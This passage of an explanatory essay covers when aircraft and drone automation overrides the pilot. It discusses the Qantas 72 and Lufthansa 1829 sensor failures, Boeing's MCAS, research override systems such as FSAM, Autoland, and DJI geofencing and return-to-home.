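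The nose reached 8.4° below the horizon, and almost everyone who was not strapped in hit the ceiling. More than 60 passengers had their seat belts unfastened. The upset injured at least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew, 12 of them seriously. The aircraft lost 690 feet before the captain returned it to cruising height. Less than three minutes later it pitched down again, more gently, and this time the stick had no effect for about 2.8 seconds. By then the computers' self-checks had detected enough discrepancies to put the aircraft into alternate law. The crew diverted to Learmonth.

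Airbus had introduced the flaw when it replaced the original filter, which had shown a problem in flight tests in the early 1990s. The new filter handled single spikes, sudden jumps and runaway readings well. Airbus engineers assumed that it could cope with any fault in a single unit, but their safety analysis did not cover repeated spikes. The ATSB doubted that more simulation would have helped, since nobody would have thought to test two spikes 1.2 seconds apart without already suspecting the problem.

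Within about a week, Airbus told crews to switch off an air-data unit that showed this type of fault. It later rewrote the filter, removing the 1.2-second wait and adding a check that rejects a unit whose angle-of-attack reading oscillates.

The accident was the only one of its kind in 28 million flight hours on the A330 and its sister aircraft, the A340, or about 3.6 per 100 million hours. With only one event to count, the true rate could be several times higher or lower. The estimated rate was within what certification rules allowed for a "hazardous" failure, a category that includes serious injuries to a relatively small proportion of the people aboard. The ATSB thought it very unlikely that the flaw could have destroyed an aircraft, because Airbus had restricted the protections near the ground. Below 500 feet, stall protection acts only after the measured angle has been too high for two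 seconds, and the computers would reject a unit whose false reading lasted that long. The pitch-up function does not work at approach speeds or with the landing gear or flaps down.

### Lufthansa 1829: two frozen sensors that agreed

Comparing sensors works only if the faulty ones are in the minority. On 5 November 2014, two of the three angle-of-attack sensors on an Airbus A321 froze at nearly the same angle as the aircraft climbed out of Bilbao. The BFU described the sequence of events in an interim report, and Aviation Safety Network's *Serious incident Airbus A321-231 D-AIDP, Wednesday 5 November 2014* identifies the flight as Lufthansa 1829, bound for Munich.

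The aircraft had taken off in rain. About eight minutes later, with the outside air at −35 °C, the readings from sensors 1 and 2 stuck at roughly 4.5°. At first this was harmless, because 4.5° was a safe angle at the aircraft's speed. As the Mach number rose in the climb, AlphaProt fell to 0.3° below the frozen value. When the co-pilot noticed something odd about the speed display and disconnected the autopilot, stall protection immediately lowered the nose.

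Lowering the nose normally reduces the angle of attack, and the protection then eases off. Here the true angle fell but the frozen readings did not, so the protection stayed on. The aircraft also gained speed in the descent, which lowered AlphaProt further. The co-pilot pulled the stick as much as three-quarters of the way back, but the aircraft still descended at up to 4,000 feet a minute. After about 45 seconds the commander took the controls and pulled fully back. He levelled off at about 27,000 feet, some 4,000 feet below where the descent began.

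He then had to hold the stick more than halfway back to stay level. The crew found no suitable procedure in their handbook and exchanged text messages with their company's engineers. About a minute into the upset, the computers had rejected sensor 3, the only one still working, because its readings differed from those of the other two. The crew switched off that sensor's air-data unit at the engineers' suggestion, but nothing changed. After looking at the readings, the engineers suspected that sensors 1 and 2 had frozen and suggested switching off unit 2. The crew did so, which left too few units for normal law, and the aircraft went into alternate law. The nose-down command stopped, and the autopilot and automatic trim worked again. The override had lasted about 55 minutes.

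In December 2014 Airbus warned operators that in such a case even pulling the stick fully back might not stop the descent. It told crews to switch off two of the three air-data units, and European regulators made the procedure compulsory the next day. Crews now had written instructions for cancelling the override, but the method is indirect because it deprives the computers of good data as well as bad. The manufacturer examined the sensors with the BFU present and found no damage or contamination that explained why they had stuck.

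The same fault can also keep the controls from overriding the pilot when they should. In November 2008 an A320 crashed into the sea off Perpignan, France, killing all seven people aboard. The Flight Safety Foundation says that water had entered two of the aircraft's angle-of-attack sensors during a rinse three days earlier, and froze at about 32,000 feet. The crew later slowed the aircraft to check its low-speed protection. The true angle of attack increased, but the readings from the frozen sensors did not, and the protection failed to prevent a stall.

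Airbus had considered a similar failure when it developed the A330. According to the ATSB, it knew that two matching false readings would make the computers reject the correct one, but it judged a simultaneous failure "extremely improbable", which under the certification guidance means less than once in a billion flight hours. A shared cause can make such a failure much more likely. If each sensor froze once in 100,000 hours, and the failures were independent, two particular sensors would freeze in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. But the sensors fly through the same rain and cold air, and if only 1% of freezes affected both, they would freeze together about once in 10 million hours.

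### MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing designed MCAS, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, to make the 737 MAX fly as pilots expected, but in two accidents it in effect overruled them. Jalopnik's *Here's Everything Boeing Did To Fix The 737 MAX* explains that the MAX has larger engines than the previous 737, and that Boeing had to mount them higher and further forward, which changed the aircraft's aerodynamic balance. The FAA's *Technical Advisory Board on the Design Change to the B737 MAX* (2020) describes MCAS as part of a system that improves the aircraft's handling in pitch at certain speeds and angles of attack.

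MCAS acts on the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail to which the elevator is attached. Pilots trim an aircraft by tilting the stabiliser until the nose stays where they want it without pressure on the control column. On the MAX they do this with a switch that drives an electric motor. In manual flight, MCAS tilted the stabiliser to lower the nose when the measured angle of attack was too high.

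The US aviation regulator, the FAA (2020), identified three faults in the original design that reinforced one another:

- MCAS relied on a single angle-of-attack sensor, although the aircraft had two.
- When a pilot used the trim switch to raise the nose and then released it, the release reset MCAS. If the reading was still high five seconds later, MCAS lowered the nose again. Even a brief touch of the switch had this effect.
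- Each command moved the stabiliser by a fixed amount from wherever it already was, and the total had no limit that preserved the pilot's control.

So the pilot's attempt to correct MCAS also allowed it to act again. If each MCAS command moves the stabiliser by *d* and the pilot takes back *r*, then after *n* rounds the stabiliser is *n*(*d* − *r*) further nose-down than at the start. If the pilot takes back 80% of the movement each time, the aircraft is out of trim by a full MCAS command after five rounds. Eventually pulling on the column is no longer enough, because the elevator cannot overcome the stabiliser.

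Lion Air Flight 610 crashed shortly after taking off from Jakarta on 29 October 2018. Indonesian investigators found that its replacement angle-of-attack sensor had been miscalibrated during a repair and that nobody had detected the error. On 7 November the FAA issued an emergency directive that told crews to respond with a revised version of the runaway stabiliser procedure. That procedure includes switching off the electric trim, so crews did have a control that could cancel MCAS. Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed shortly after leaving Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, and the FAA grounded the MAX three days later. The two crashes killed 346 people, according to Transport Topics' *FAA Spells Out Design Changes Needed in Grounded Boeing Jet*.

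A cancel control is of little use to pilots who do not know about the system they need to cancel. According to The Washington Post's *FAA gives preliminary approval on design fixes for 737 Max* (2020), Boeing played down MCAS so that regulators would not require costlier pilot training, and a reference to the system was removed from an FAA-approved manual. The agency's warning after the first crash did not name MCAS either. Unlike guide dog handlers, who accept that the dog may overrule them, these pilots had not agreed beforehand to let the system do so.

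An international panel of regulators blamed both Boeing and the FAA for errors in certifying the system. Kyle Arnold reports in *FAA calls for changes to how new planes are certified* that the panel wanted the FAA to spend more time on how pilots interact with new features.

Boeing's redesign, which the FAA approved in November 2020 after a review of more than 22 months, addressed each of these faults:

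| | Original MCAS | Redesigned MCAS |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sensors | One | Two, with safeguards against acting on a faulty reading |
| Repetition | Again five seconds after each use of the pilot's trim switch | Once per high-angle event, until the angle has come back down |
| Authority | Fixed steps that could add up | Stops while the elevator can still control the aircraft |
| Alert when the sensors disagree | Worked only if the airline had chosen an optional display | Standard on every aircraft |

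Pilots can now counteract MCAS with the control column alone. The FAA also required that, after any foreseeable failure of the stabiliser system, safe flight must not depend on how quickly the crew carries out an emergency procedure. Boeing added a monitor that compares the commands of the two flight control computers and stops any erroneous commands. It revised or added eight emergency procedures, and pilots received new training. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020) made the changes compulsory and replaced the directive issued after the Lion Air crash.

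### What the failures have in common

On all of these flights, the aircraft received a false reading of a high angle of attack. It responded by lowering its nose while a pilot was flying by hand and trying to raise it.

The number of angle-of-attack sensors alone does not explain these events. MCAS used one sensor and did not check its reading against another. Lufthansa 1829 had three, but two gave matching wrong readings. Qantas 72 also had three, two of them healthy, but its software detected the bad reading and still used it. Adding a sensor helps only if it fails independently of the others and the software handles disagreement correctly at every step, including when it returns to normal operation.

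The outcomes differed mainly because some overrides had more authority than others. On Qantas 72 the computers could move the elevator about 10° for a couple of seconds. On Lufthansa 1829 the nose-down command did not end by itself, but the pilots had enough control left to fly level. MCAS could keep adding to its earlier commands until the pilots no longer had enough control to do so.

All the crews had difficulty identifying the cause. The Qantas pilots received stall and overspeed warnings and a constantly changing list of faults, but none of the messages clearly identified the air-data unit they needed to switch off. The Lufthansa crew needed help from engineers on the ground. The MAX crews had to recognise a runaway stabiliser from movements that stopped whenever they used the trim switch and started again seconds later.

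Auto GCAS is designed not to intervene when its data is unreliable, and the redesigns of the A330's filter and MCAS made those systems less likely to act on bad data. But withdrawing protection can also put a crew at risk, as Air France Flight 447 shows. In June 2009, ice crystals probably blocked the A330's airspeed sensors over the Atlantic. The measured speeds disagreed, the autopilot disconnected, and the aircraft dropped to alternate law, which removed its stall protection. The crew then stalled the aircraft and did not recognise the stall, and everyone aboard died. Removing the protection was reasonable when the computers had no reliable speed data, but the pilots lost it during a confusing emergency.

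### Evidence that envelope protection prevents accidents

The evidence that these protections help comes mostly from individual flights. In July 2012, the crew of an Air France A321 approaching Paris failed to notice that they were losing speed, and stall protection triggered. Nothing was damaged. The French investigators, BEA, described the incident in *Undetected Decrease in Approach Speed, Triggering of High Angle of Attack Protection* (2014). The protection responded to a real hazard, but this doesn't prove that the plane would have crashed without it, because the crew might have noticed the low speed in time or responded to a stall warning.

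In January 2009 an A320 lost thrust in both engines after hitting birds, and its captain landed it on the Hudson River in New York. US accident investigators found that stall protection was active in the last 150 feet of the descent, so he could pull the stick fully back without risk of stalling. They also noted that the software kept the aircraft below the highest angle of attack that normal law could allow. The protection probably made a difficult landing easier to fly, but it is hard to say whether the passengers would have survived without it.

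American Airlines Flight 587, an older Airbus A300 that lacked this kind of protection, crashed in November 2001 after its pilot's rudder movements overloaded the tail fin and broke it off. Software that limited those movements might have prevented the crash. The crash supports limiting the rudder, but it provides little evidence about how well the existing limits on pitch and angle of attack work.

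These cases make it plausible that envelope protection has helped, but the evidence is much less certain than for Auto GCAS. The F-16 system acts so late that a crash would usually be likely without it, and the US Air Force counts its saves. Airliner protections act earlier and more gently, often when the pilots could still have recovered, and there seems to be no comparable public tally. Comparing the rates of loss-of-control crashes per million flights for protected and unprotected airliners would provide better evidence, but it would still be necessary to separate the effect of the limits from those of newer engines, better instruments and changes in training.

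## Research systems that decide when to take an aircraft from its crew

Envelope protection on an airliner monitors only a few quantities, such as speed and angle of attack. Researchers have tried to build a supervisory system that assesses the whole flight, including the crew, before it takes the controls.

Ella Atkins, an aerospace engineer at the University of Michigan, proposed an early rule for such a supervisor in *Driver Override for Safety-Critical Vehicles and Networks* (2009). The operator keeps final authority until the vehicle meets "grave risk", and the automation then overrides only to restore a safe state. The automation has to predict near-term risk, work out how to reduce it, warn the operator if there is time, and act just before the risk becomes grave.

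To apply this rule, engineers need a way to measure risk and a definition of "grave". *An Autonomous Override System to Prevent Airborne Loss of Control* (Balachandran and Atkins, 2016) supplied both with a program called Flight Safety Assessment and Management (FSAM). It assigns a penalty to every unsafe state and every override, then picks the action with the lower expected penalty.

### How FSAM chooses

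FSAM treats a flight as a Markov decision process. In this kind of model, the probability of each possible next state depends only on the current state and the action taken. FSAM's state has four parts:

- **Aircraft motion:** position, speed, attitude, control inputs, flaps and landing gear, and also which controller is flying, for how long, and how many overrides there have been.
- **Aircraft health:** the condition of the engines, control surfaces and support systems such as anti-icing.
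- **Crew:** who is in the cockpit, whether each pilot is normal, fatigued or unconscious, and whether their activity looks abnormal.
- **Weather:** wind, visibility, temperature and precipitation.

It can either do nothing or switch controller, which takes control from the pilot or gives it back. Neither action is a warning, although Atkins's 2009 rule called for one.

In their simulations, Balachandran and Atkins used these costs:

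| Event | Cost |
| --- | --- |
| Speed, bank angle or altitude outside its limits | 1,000 for each, at every step |
| Overriding a pilot who is fit and behaving normally | 10 |
| Switching again after *T* seconds with the current controller | 5/*T* |
| Number of overrides | 0.8 each |

The full design also penalises leaving the flight plan, and leaving the controls with a pilot who is absent, unconscious, tired or behaving strangely.

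To choose an action, FSAM builds a tree of simulated futures. From the current state it tries both actions, draws *C* random next states for each, and repeats this from every new state until the tree is *H* steps deep. It then works backwards. If *R* is the reward for an action (a cost counts as a negative reward), the value of a state with *H* steps left is

*V*<sub>H</sub> = the larger, over the two actions, of *R* + 0.7 × (average *V*<sub>H−1</sub> of the sampled next states).

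The 0.7 is a discount factor, so a penalty one step away counts for 70% of the same penalty now. With two actions and 40 samples per action, a full tree would have (2 × 40)<sup>5</sup>, or about 3.3 billion, end points after five steps, so Balachandran and Atkins draw fewer samples at each deeper level.

### Override now, later or never

A simplified example shows what these numbers imply. Suppose the pilot has been flying for 10 seconds since the last switch. Overriding now costs 10 + 5/10 + 0.8 = 11.3, and we can assume that it prevents any violation. Never overriding costs nothing unless the aircraft breaks a limit. If it would do so once, *k* steps ahead, with probability *p*, the expected cost is *p* × 1,000 × 0.7<sup>*k*</sup>. Overriding is then cheaper when

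*p* > 11.3 / (1,000 × 0.7<sup>*k*</sup>).

| Steps until the violation | Discounted cost of the violation | Override if *p* is above |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 700 | 0.016 |
| 5 | 168 | 0.067 |
| 10 | 28 | 0.40 |
| 13 | 9.7 | never |

With these weights, FSAM would let a pilot continue towards a violation that was certain to happen 13 steps later, if it lasted only one step. Violations usually last longer, which lowers the threshold. If the aircraft would stay outside its limits for three steps starting at the tenth, the threshold falls from 0.40 to about 0.18.

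FSAM can also override later. Waiting one step reduces the discounted penalty for an override from 11.3 to about 7.9, and the pilot may correct the problem in the meantime. Even if the pilot does not, waiting is better unless it raises the probability of a violation five steps ahead by more than about two percentage points. The discount therefore produces the just-in-time behaviour that Atkins wanted, without a separate rule for waiting.

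The penalty for an override depends on the crew's condition. It is 10 only when the pilot is fit and behaving normally. When the pilot is unconscious, it drops to 1.3, and the threshold for a violation five steps ahead falls from about 7% to under 1%.

The designers choose all these weights. By giving one step outside the limits a weight of 1,000 and a needless override of a competent pilot a weight of 10, they judge the first to be 100 times as bad. Balachandran and Atkins suggest that accident data could help set the weights, and that the weights could vary with the phase of flight. A stall at high altitude, for example, could carry a smaller penalty than one near the ground.

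### The simulated dive and stall

Balachandran and Atkins tested FSAM on a computer model of a Twin Otter, a small propeller aircraft. In the first case, high terrain set a minimum altitude of 2,400 metres, and the simulated pilot put the aircraft into a dive. FSAM switched to an automatic controller only when the aircraft was close to that minimum. The controller climbed to 2,500 metres, and FSAM then returned control to the pilot. In the second case, FSAM took over as the speed fell towards a stall, and the controller increased the speed.

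If a pilot keeps pushing the nose down, FSAM will eventually take control permanently. Each override adds to the count that FSAM penalises, so returning control to a pilot who will soon need another override scores steadily worse. This prevents control from switching back and forth, but it would be a serious problem if the pilot were right and FSAM wrong.

The calculation also has to finish in time to be useful. On an eight-core desktop computer, looking ahead five one-second decision steps took 0.041 seconds, ten steps took 0.623 seconds, and 15 steps took more than 25 seconds. These runs used 40 samples per action and calculated the aircraft's motion at 0.1-second intervals. Looking five seconds ahead may be enough for a stall, but avoiding a mountain requires looking further.

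One way to save computing time is to make later steps longer. Five steps lasting one, two, three, four and five seconds cover 15 seconds, and the calculation took 0.119 seconds. However, the formula applies the discount to each step regardless of its length, so this change would also make the system much quicker to override. In the simplified example, a violation 15 seconds away would justify an override if its probability exceeded 0.067 with these longer steps, but never with one-second steps.

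These tests held aircraft health, crew health and weather constant, so they did not cover the parts of FSAM that distinguish it from ordinary envelope protection. The pilot was a set of equations that imitate human control inputs. Balachandran and Atkins do not claim to be able to detect fatigue or abnormal behaviour from sensors, so the most novel part of the state remains a placeholder.

### A take-off that the computer would have stopped

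*Markov Decision Process Framework for Flight Safety Assessment and Management*, a companion paper by Balachandran and Atkins, applies the method to take-off. It divides the possible combinations of speed and distance along the runway into regions. In some the aircraft can still stop, in others it can still take off after an engine failure, and in one it can do neither. Adding pitch, position across the runway, thrust, engine health and the choice of controller gives 76,800 states, few enough for a computer to solve the problem in advance and store the answers in a table.

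The test case was Emirates Flight 407, an Airbus A340 that left Melbourne on 20 March 2009. The crew had entered a weight of 262.9 tonnes instead of 362.9, so the aircraft used too little thrust. It ran past the end of the runway and struck its tail before it climbed away, and the crew returned safely. In the simulation, FSAM took over and rejected the take-off when the aircraft was too slow for the distance it had covered. The aircraft stopped well before the end of the runway.

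The result depends on Balachandran and Atkins's assumption, built into their simulations, that the aircraft is more likely to enter an unsafe state with the pilot in control than with the automatic controller. They acknowledge that a faulty instrument could reverse this, as it did on Qantas 72 and Lufthansa 1829. A take-off system would also have to allow for the original mistake in the weight, because a heavier aircraft needs more room to stop as well as to take off.

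The take-off version has a switch that lets the pilot request control, but it is not a true cancel control because FSAM can ignore the request. FSAM weighs a penalty for ignoring it against the other penalties, and Balachandran and Atkins set that penalty to zero in the runway example.

### An automatic go-around with a person at the controls

*Piloted Simulation Evaluation of a Model-Predictive Automatic Recovery System*, by Litt, Liu and colleagues, describes a test at NASA's Glenn Research Center in which a pilot flew a simulator with a system that could take over. The research was a response to the crash of Asiana Flight 214, a Boeing 777 that hit a seawall short of the runway at San Francisco in July 2013. Eight seconds before impact, the plane was 125 feet up and flying at 112 knots, 25 below its reference landing speed. The throttles began to move forward then, but five seconds later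 the engines had reached only about half power.

Because jet engines take seconds to deliver thrust, a system that waits for the speed to become dangerous may act too late. The NASA system therefore predicts the result of a go-around, in which the aircraft abandons the landing and climbs away:

1. Once a second, it simulates a full-throttle go-around from the aircraft's current state, looking 20 seconds ahead. This takes about 0.4 seconds to compute.
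2. If the aircraft would sink below 50 feet before reaching the runway area, the system takes over. It applies full throttle, levels the wings and raises the nose to 15°.
3. If the aircraft gets within about 1,000 feet of the runway and below 50 feet without triggering a go-around, the system switches off and lets the pilot land.

This system works on the same principle as Auto GCAS, which has to save a fast aircraft in a dive, but it deals with a slow one whose engines may be idling.

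The pilot flew acceptable landings and several deliberately bad approaches from three nautical miles out. Litt and colleagues describe five approaches that the system broke off. One was a late dive from too high, two were steady descents aimed short of the runway, and in two the speed fell dangerously low. In one of the slow approaches, the pilot pushed the nose down just before the system triggered, and the aircraft came fairly close to the ground before it climbed. The system updated its prediction once a second, which was too slow in this case. At the fastest descent in their examples, 3,128 feet per minute, an aircraft falls 52 feet in one second, which is more than the 50-foot margin.

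The system also made false overrides. Litt and colleagues conclude that it allowed normal operation "in all instances", but they report that it occasionally triggered on approaches that looked acceptable, and that one good landing nearly triggered a go-around. They don't give the number of flights, so we can't calculate an error rate. The errors came partly from a simplification: the system subtracted the predicted loss of height at the aircraft's present position, although the aircraft would reach its lowest point further on, perhaps over the runway. Litt and colleagues propose correcting this and replacing the abrupt 50-foot boundary with a slope.

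The prediction was easier in the simulator than it would be in service because it used the simulated aircraft's exact mass and aerodynamic properties and ignored wind.

Litt and colleagues wanted pilots to be able to override the system, for instance in an emergency landing, but pilots could not disengage the tested version once it triggered. An override would have mattered in the landing on the Hudson River, where the system would presumably have treated the river as a place to avoid and raised the nose to 15° without the engine thrust to climb.

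### When to hand back control

An override system must also decide when to return control. In one of FSAM's take-off simulations, the pilot raised the nose so far that the tail might hit the runway. FSAM took over, then returned control at once while the tail was still at risk, because the penalty for keeping control outweighed the penalty for a tail strike. Balachandran and Atkins fixed this by replacing the tail-strike penalty with a constraint that set the permitted probability of a tail strike at zero. The automatic controller then stayed in control until the danger had passed.

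Ordinary autopilots also return control at bad moments, since they tend to disengage when they can no longer handle a problem. In *Shared Control Between Pilots and Autopilots* (2019), Eraslan, Yildiz and Annaswamy tested a way to involve the pilot earlier. In their first design, control passes to a person when the autopilot has difficulty, which is the reverse of an override.

The trigger uses "capacity for maneuver", the unused range of the motors that move the control surfaces. If a motor uses *u* out of a maximum *u*<sub>max</sub>, the remaining fraction is 1 − |*u*|/*u*<sub>max</sub>. The system calls the pilot when this reserve starts to change at an unusual rate, roughly three standard deviations from normal.

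Fifteen volunteers, one of them a pilot, used a joystick to keep a ball inside a moving circle on a screen after a sudden change in how the simulated aircraft behaved. A sound told them when to take control:

| Timing of the sound | Delay after the fault | Tracking error | Increase in error around the fault |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Immediate | 0 s | 354 | 82 |
| Triggered by reserve capacity | 1.1 s | 348 | 26 |
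| Late | 5.5 s | 383 | 216 |

The autopilot alone had a tracking error of 478. Calling the person late did worse than calling early, but the first two tracking errors are too close to tell apart. The last column compares error in the ten seconds before and after the fault. With the late sound, the failing autopilot was still flying for more than half of the ten seconds after the fault, so much of the 216 is the autopilot's error, and the figure is a poor measure of how smoothly people took control. In a test of a milder fault with only three people, the new trigger showed no clear advantage.

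Eraslan and colleagues describe a second design, in which the autopilot flies throughout and the pilot tells it how severe the damage is and how far to relax its goals. This would avoid an abrupt change of control, but the pilot must understand the failure.

### Whether to warn or to act

A system that detects a danger can either warn the operator or take control. Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, used probability to compare the two choices. Their examples come from driving but apply to any vehicle that monitors its operator.

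In the first, the car ahead brakes hard and the driver does not react. Let *d* be the probability that the computer recognises both facts, and *r* the probability that the driver responds properly to a warning. Then

- a warning prevents the accident with probability *d* × *r*;
- automatic braking prevents it with probability *d*.

Suppose the computer recognises the danger 95% of the time and the driver's inaction 99% of the time, and that drivers respond to 80% of warnings. If the computer's errors are independent, as the model assumes, a warning prevents 75% of these accidents and automatic braking prevents 94%.

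Acting can never prevent fewer accidents in this model, because *r* cannot exceed 1. The harder part of the comparison is what happens when the computer is wrong. False warnings and false braking are equally likely, but false braking may cause a rear-end crash. Inagaki and Sheridan discuss this difference without including it in a calculation. It is simple to add. Let *p* be the probability of an unsafe situation with an inactive driver, *f* the probability that the computer sees danger in a safe situation, *M* the cost of an accident, and *E* the extra cost of braking falsely instead of warning falsely. Leaving aside drivers who are already braking, acting is better when

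*p* × *d* × (1 − *r*) × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *f* × *E*.

As time runs out, *r* falls towards zero and the case for acting gets stronger. If an engine fails early in the take-off run, for example, the crew can hear a warning and stop, so there is little reason to take the decision from them. Shortly before the aircraft reaches the last speed at which it can stop on the runway, a delay may leave too little room. The volunteers in Eraslan and colleagues' experiment needed about a second to respond to a sound they were expecting, and an aircraft rolling at 75 metres per second covers 75 metres in that time. Once the aircraft is moving too fast to stop on the runway, even a correct warning of an engine failure should not lead to a stop.

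But *E* is also large at that point, because stopping at high speed is dangerous. Balachandran and Atkins cite 97 runway overruns after rejected take-offs between 1960 and 2000, with more than 400 deaths. Authority should therefore depend on the time left and on how reliably the computer can recognise the failure, rather than staying with either the pilot or the computer for the whole take-off.

Inagaki and Sheridan's second example is a driver about to change lanes into the path of a faster car. They compare a warning with hard and soft protection, which are steering versions of Airbus's and Boeing's limits. Hard protection prevents the most accidents, but it blocks safe lane changes when the computer wrongly detects a danger. In driving-simulator experiments by Inagaki and two colleagues, drivers accepted automatic braking well but did not fully accept hard protection, even though the simulated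 computer made no errors.

Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that people accept a machine that does what they failed to do but resist one that stops them from doing what they want. If that holds for pilots, an automatic go-around may be harder to accept than Auto GCAS, because it stops a landing the pilot is trying to make.

### Systems that have flown

AeroSafety World (2008) reported that Honeywell, which makes cockpit warning systems, had fitted a prototype automatic recovery system to an Airbus A319 and flown the aircraft towards a mountain near Monterey, California, three times. The test pilot ignored the warnings as instructed, and the system recovered the aircraft. Don Bateman, Honeywell's chief engineer for flight safety avionics, had seen crews take as long as 30 seconds to respond to a real warning. His system would wait at least six to nine seconds after the "pull up" alarm before acting.

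Bateman expected pilots to distrust such a system at first, "and rightly so". He wanted them to have a switch to disable it, though designers might remove the switch after millions of flights without trouble. His target was fewer than one unwanted activation per million flights. He estimated that the best version of Honeywell's terrain warning system gave about 30 unwanted warnings per million flights. Showing with 95% confidence that a system meets his target would take about three million flights with no unwanted activations.

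Automatic emergency landing is the technology in regular use that is most similar to these systems. The US regulator first approved Garmin's Autoland in 2020, on the Piper M600, a small propeller aircraft. A passenger can start it with a button, or it can start on its own if the pilot stops responding. It chooses an airport, announces the emergency by radio, lands and stops the aircraft. A pilot who recovers can cancel it by disconnecting the autopilot. Its decision is much easier than FSAM's, since an unconscious pilot is not giving commands that might be right.

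Autoland's first complete use in an emergency, however, involved two conscious pilots. After a Beechcraft King Air lost cabin pressure over Colorado on 20 December 2025, Autoland engaged automatically and landed it at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver. The aircraft's operator, Buffalo River Aviation, said both pilots had put on oxygen masks and were able to fly, but chose to leave the system on because they were in cloud and icing conditions over mountains and did not know why the pressure had failed.

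## Drones that refuse to enter airspace or turn back on their own

A geofence, a boundary stored in a drone's software, usually enforces a rule about where drones may fly, whereas Auto GCAS and Autoland exist to prevent crashes. Because nobody is aboard, the drone can enforce the rule in ways that would be reckless in an aircraft with passengers, such as keeping its motors off or stopping in mid-air.

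Fortune (2015) describes how the method works on drones from DJI, a Chinese company that is the world's largest drone maker:

1. The drone works out its position from GPS.
2. Its software compares that position with a stored map of zones.
3. If the drone is in or near a restricted zone, the app warns the pilot and the drone refuses to enter.

How a drone responded depended on where it was. According to Popular Science's *New DJI drone policy could fuel even more conspiracy theories*, a drone inside a restricted zone would not take off, and one that flew up to the edge slowed down and hovered. Not taking off is a refusal, while hovering at the edge limits the pilot's command, because the drone flies forward only as far as the boundary. In some zones the app only shows a warning.

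A moving drone has to start braking before it reaches the boundary. If it flies at speed *v*, reacts after *t* seconds, brakes at a rate *a* and may be wrong about its position by *e*, it needs a margin of

*vt* + *v*² / (2*a*) + *e*.

A drone flying at 15 metres per second needs a margin of about 41 metres to stop before a boundary, assuming a delay of half a second, braking of 4 metres per second squared and a position error of 5 metres. At half that speed, it needs about 16 metres.

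Checking a drone's position against a map is much easier to compute than the recovery of a diving F-16, but the software cannot determine from position alone whether the flight is allowed. The pilot may have permission, or the map may be wrong. benchmark.pl's *Drony DJI z nową funkcją w Europie* reports that some European pilots were outside every official zone but could not take off because DJI's own map restricted the spot. Those were false overrides, but the software can also make the opposite mistake. Centrum.cz's *Zelená na mapě DJI neznamená povolený let* warns Czech pilots that a flight may be illegal even if the drone takes off.

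### Return-to-home

Many drones can also abandon a flight and come back. DJI (2025) lists a lost connection to the controller and a critically low battery as triggers for its return-to-home function. In the basic version, the drone climbs to a preset height, flies straight to its takeoff point, and lands.

A drone that flies home because its battery is low overrides its pilot if the pilot is still steering it away. The pilot can normally cancel the return, but the drone may then run out of charge on the way back. Once the battery has only enough charge to land, DJI drones typically descend whatever the pilot does, although the pilot can still steer them on the way down. If a drone returns because it has lost its link to the controller, the pilot cannot cancel the return until the link is restored.

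Software that decides when a drone should turn back needs to estimate the energy required for the trip, which depends on the wind. A drone with an airspeed of 15 metres per second covers 3 kilometres in 200 seconds on a calm day, but needs 600 seconds against a 10-metre-per-second headwind. A trigger set at a fixed battery level would either interrupt many safe flights in calm weather or act too late in wind.

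The return can cause a collision, because a straight line home may not be the way the drone came. If the drone loses its link behind a tower and the preset height is lower than the tower, it will fly straight towards the tower. The initial climb is dangerous under a bridge or a tree. A helicopter might also cross the drone's path while the pilot cannot control the drone.

Obstacle sensors reduce the risk. Space.com's *Obstacle Avoidance* explains that DJI drones with these sensors brake and hover by default when they detect an obstacle, though pilots can set them to fly round it or switch the function off. According to the guide, the sensors sometimes miss obstacles, and most have a maximum range of 18 metres. Based on the braking figures above, a drone could stop within that distance only at speeds below about 10 metres per second. Hovering can also be unsafe on a low-battery return, because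 it uses charge the drone needs to get home.

### ICAROUS

NASA's ICAROUS (Independent Configurable Architecture for Reliable Operations of Unmanned Systems) is research software that runs on a drone alongside the autopilot. As a form of run-time assurance, it checks whether the drone is about to leave its permitted area, enter a forbidden one, hit a known obstacle or come too close to another aircraft. If so, it takes over, computes a way out (often a new route) and has the autopilot fly it before resuming the mission.

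Like Auto ICAS on fighters, ICAROUS has to avoid one danger without creating another, for example by turning a drone away from traffic while keeping it out of forbidden zones. NASA researchers have mathematically verified its core algorithms, but as with Auto GCAS, such proofs depend on accurate position and traffic data.

In flight tests, NASA varied the separation distance and the warning time to see how they affected the drone's ability to avoid traffic while staying inside its boundaries. Both settings involve a trade-off between false and missed overrides. Two drones approaching head-on at 15 metres per second each close 600 metres in 20 seconds, so a 20-second warning requires far more range than a consumer drone's obstacle cameras provide. The software can detect aircraft at that range if they broadcast their positions, but it will miss those that don't unless its other sensors detect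 them.

### How DJI came to enforce no-fly zones

DJI introduced geofencing voluntarily in 2013, when, according to DJI (2024), small mass-produced drones were new and aviation authorities needed time to put safeguards in place. Popular Science instead dates the no-fly zones to 2015, after a DJI Phantom crashed on the White House lawn. The earlier date is right for airports, since Associated Press' *Drone maker plans software to block Washington* (2015) reported that DJI drones already blocked flights around some 700 of them.

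The crash led DJI to create a no-fly zone over Washington with a radius of 25 kilometres. On 28 January, the company announced a mandatory update that would stop three Phantom 2 models from taking off inside the zone (statement reproduced in Newsshooter, 2015). DJI said it was helping users comply with an existing FAA restriction.

Security writer Bruce Schneier objected to DJI's no-fly-zone update within weeks. In *Programming No-Fly Zones into Drones* (2015), he compared it to digital rights management, the software locks that restrict copying of films and music, and predicted that it would fail in the same ways. The comparison fits pilots who are determined to break the rule better than those who don't know it exists, and DJI has said it was trying to prevent inadvertent flights into these zones.

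On 31 December 2015, DJI (2015) released a public test version of a system called GEO. It added live information about temporary restrictions, such as those for forest fires, stadium events and VIP travel, and showed zones around prisons and power plants. Pilots with an account verified by payment card or phone number could unlock some zones themselves, but not the one over Washington.

DJI's later guide for professional users, on its DJI Enterprise site, sets out these types of zone:

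| Zone | What the drone did | What an authorised pilot needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Warning or enhanced warning | Warned the pilot | Nothing |
| Authorization | Refused to fly | A confirmed identity and a declaration that the pilot had permission |
| Restricted | Refused to fly | A licence from DJI, issued after a review of the pilot's documents |
| Altitude | Stayed below a set height | The same licence |

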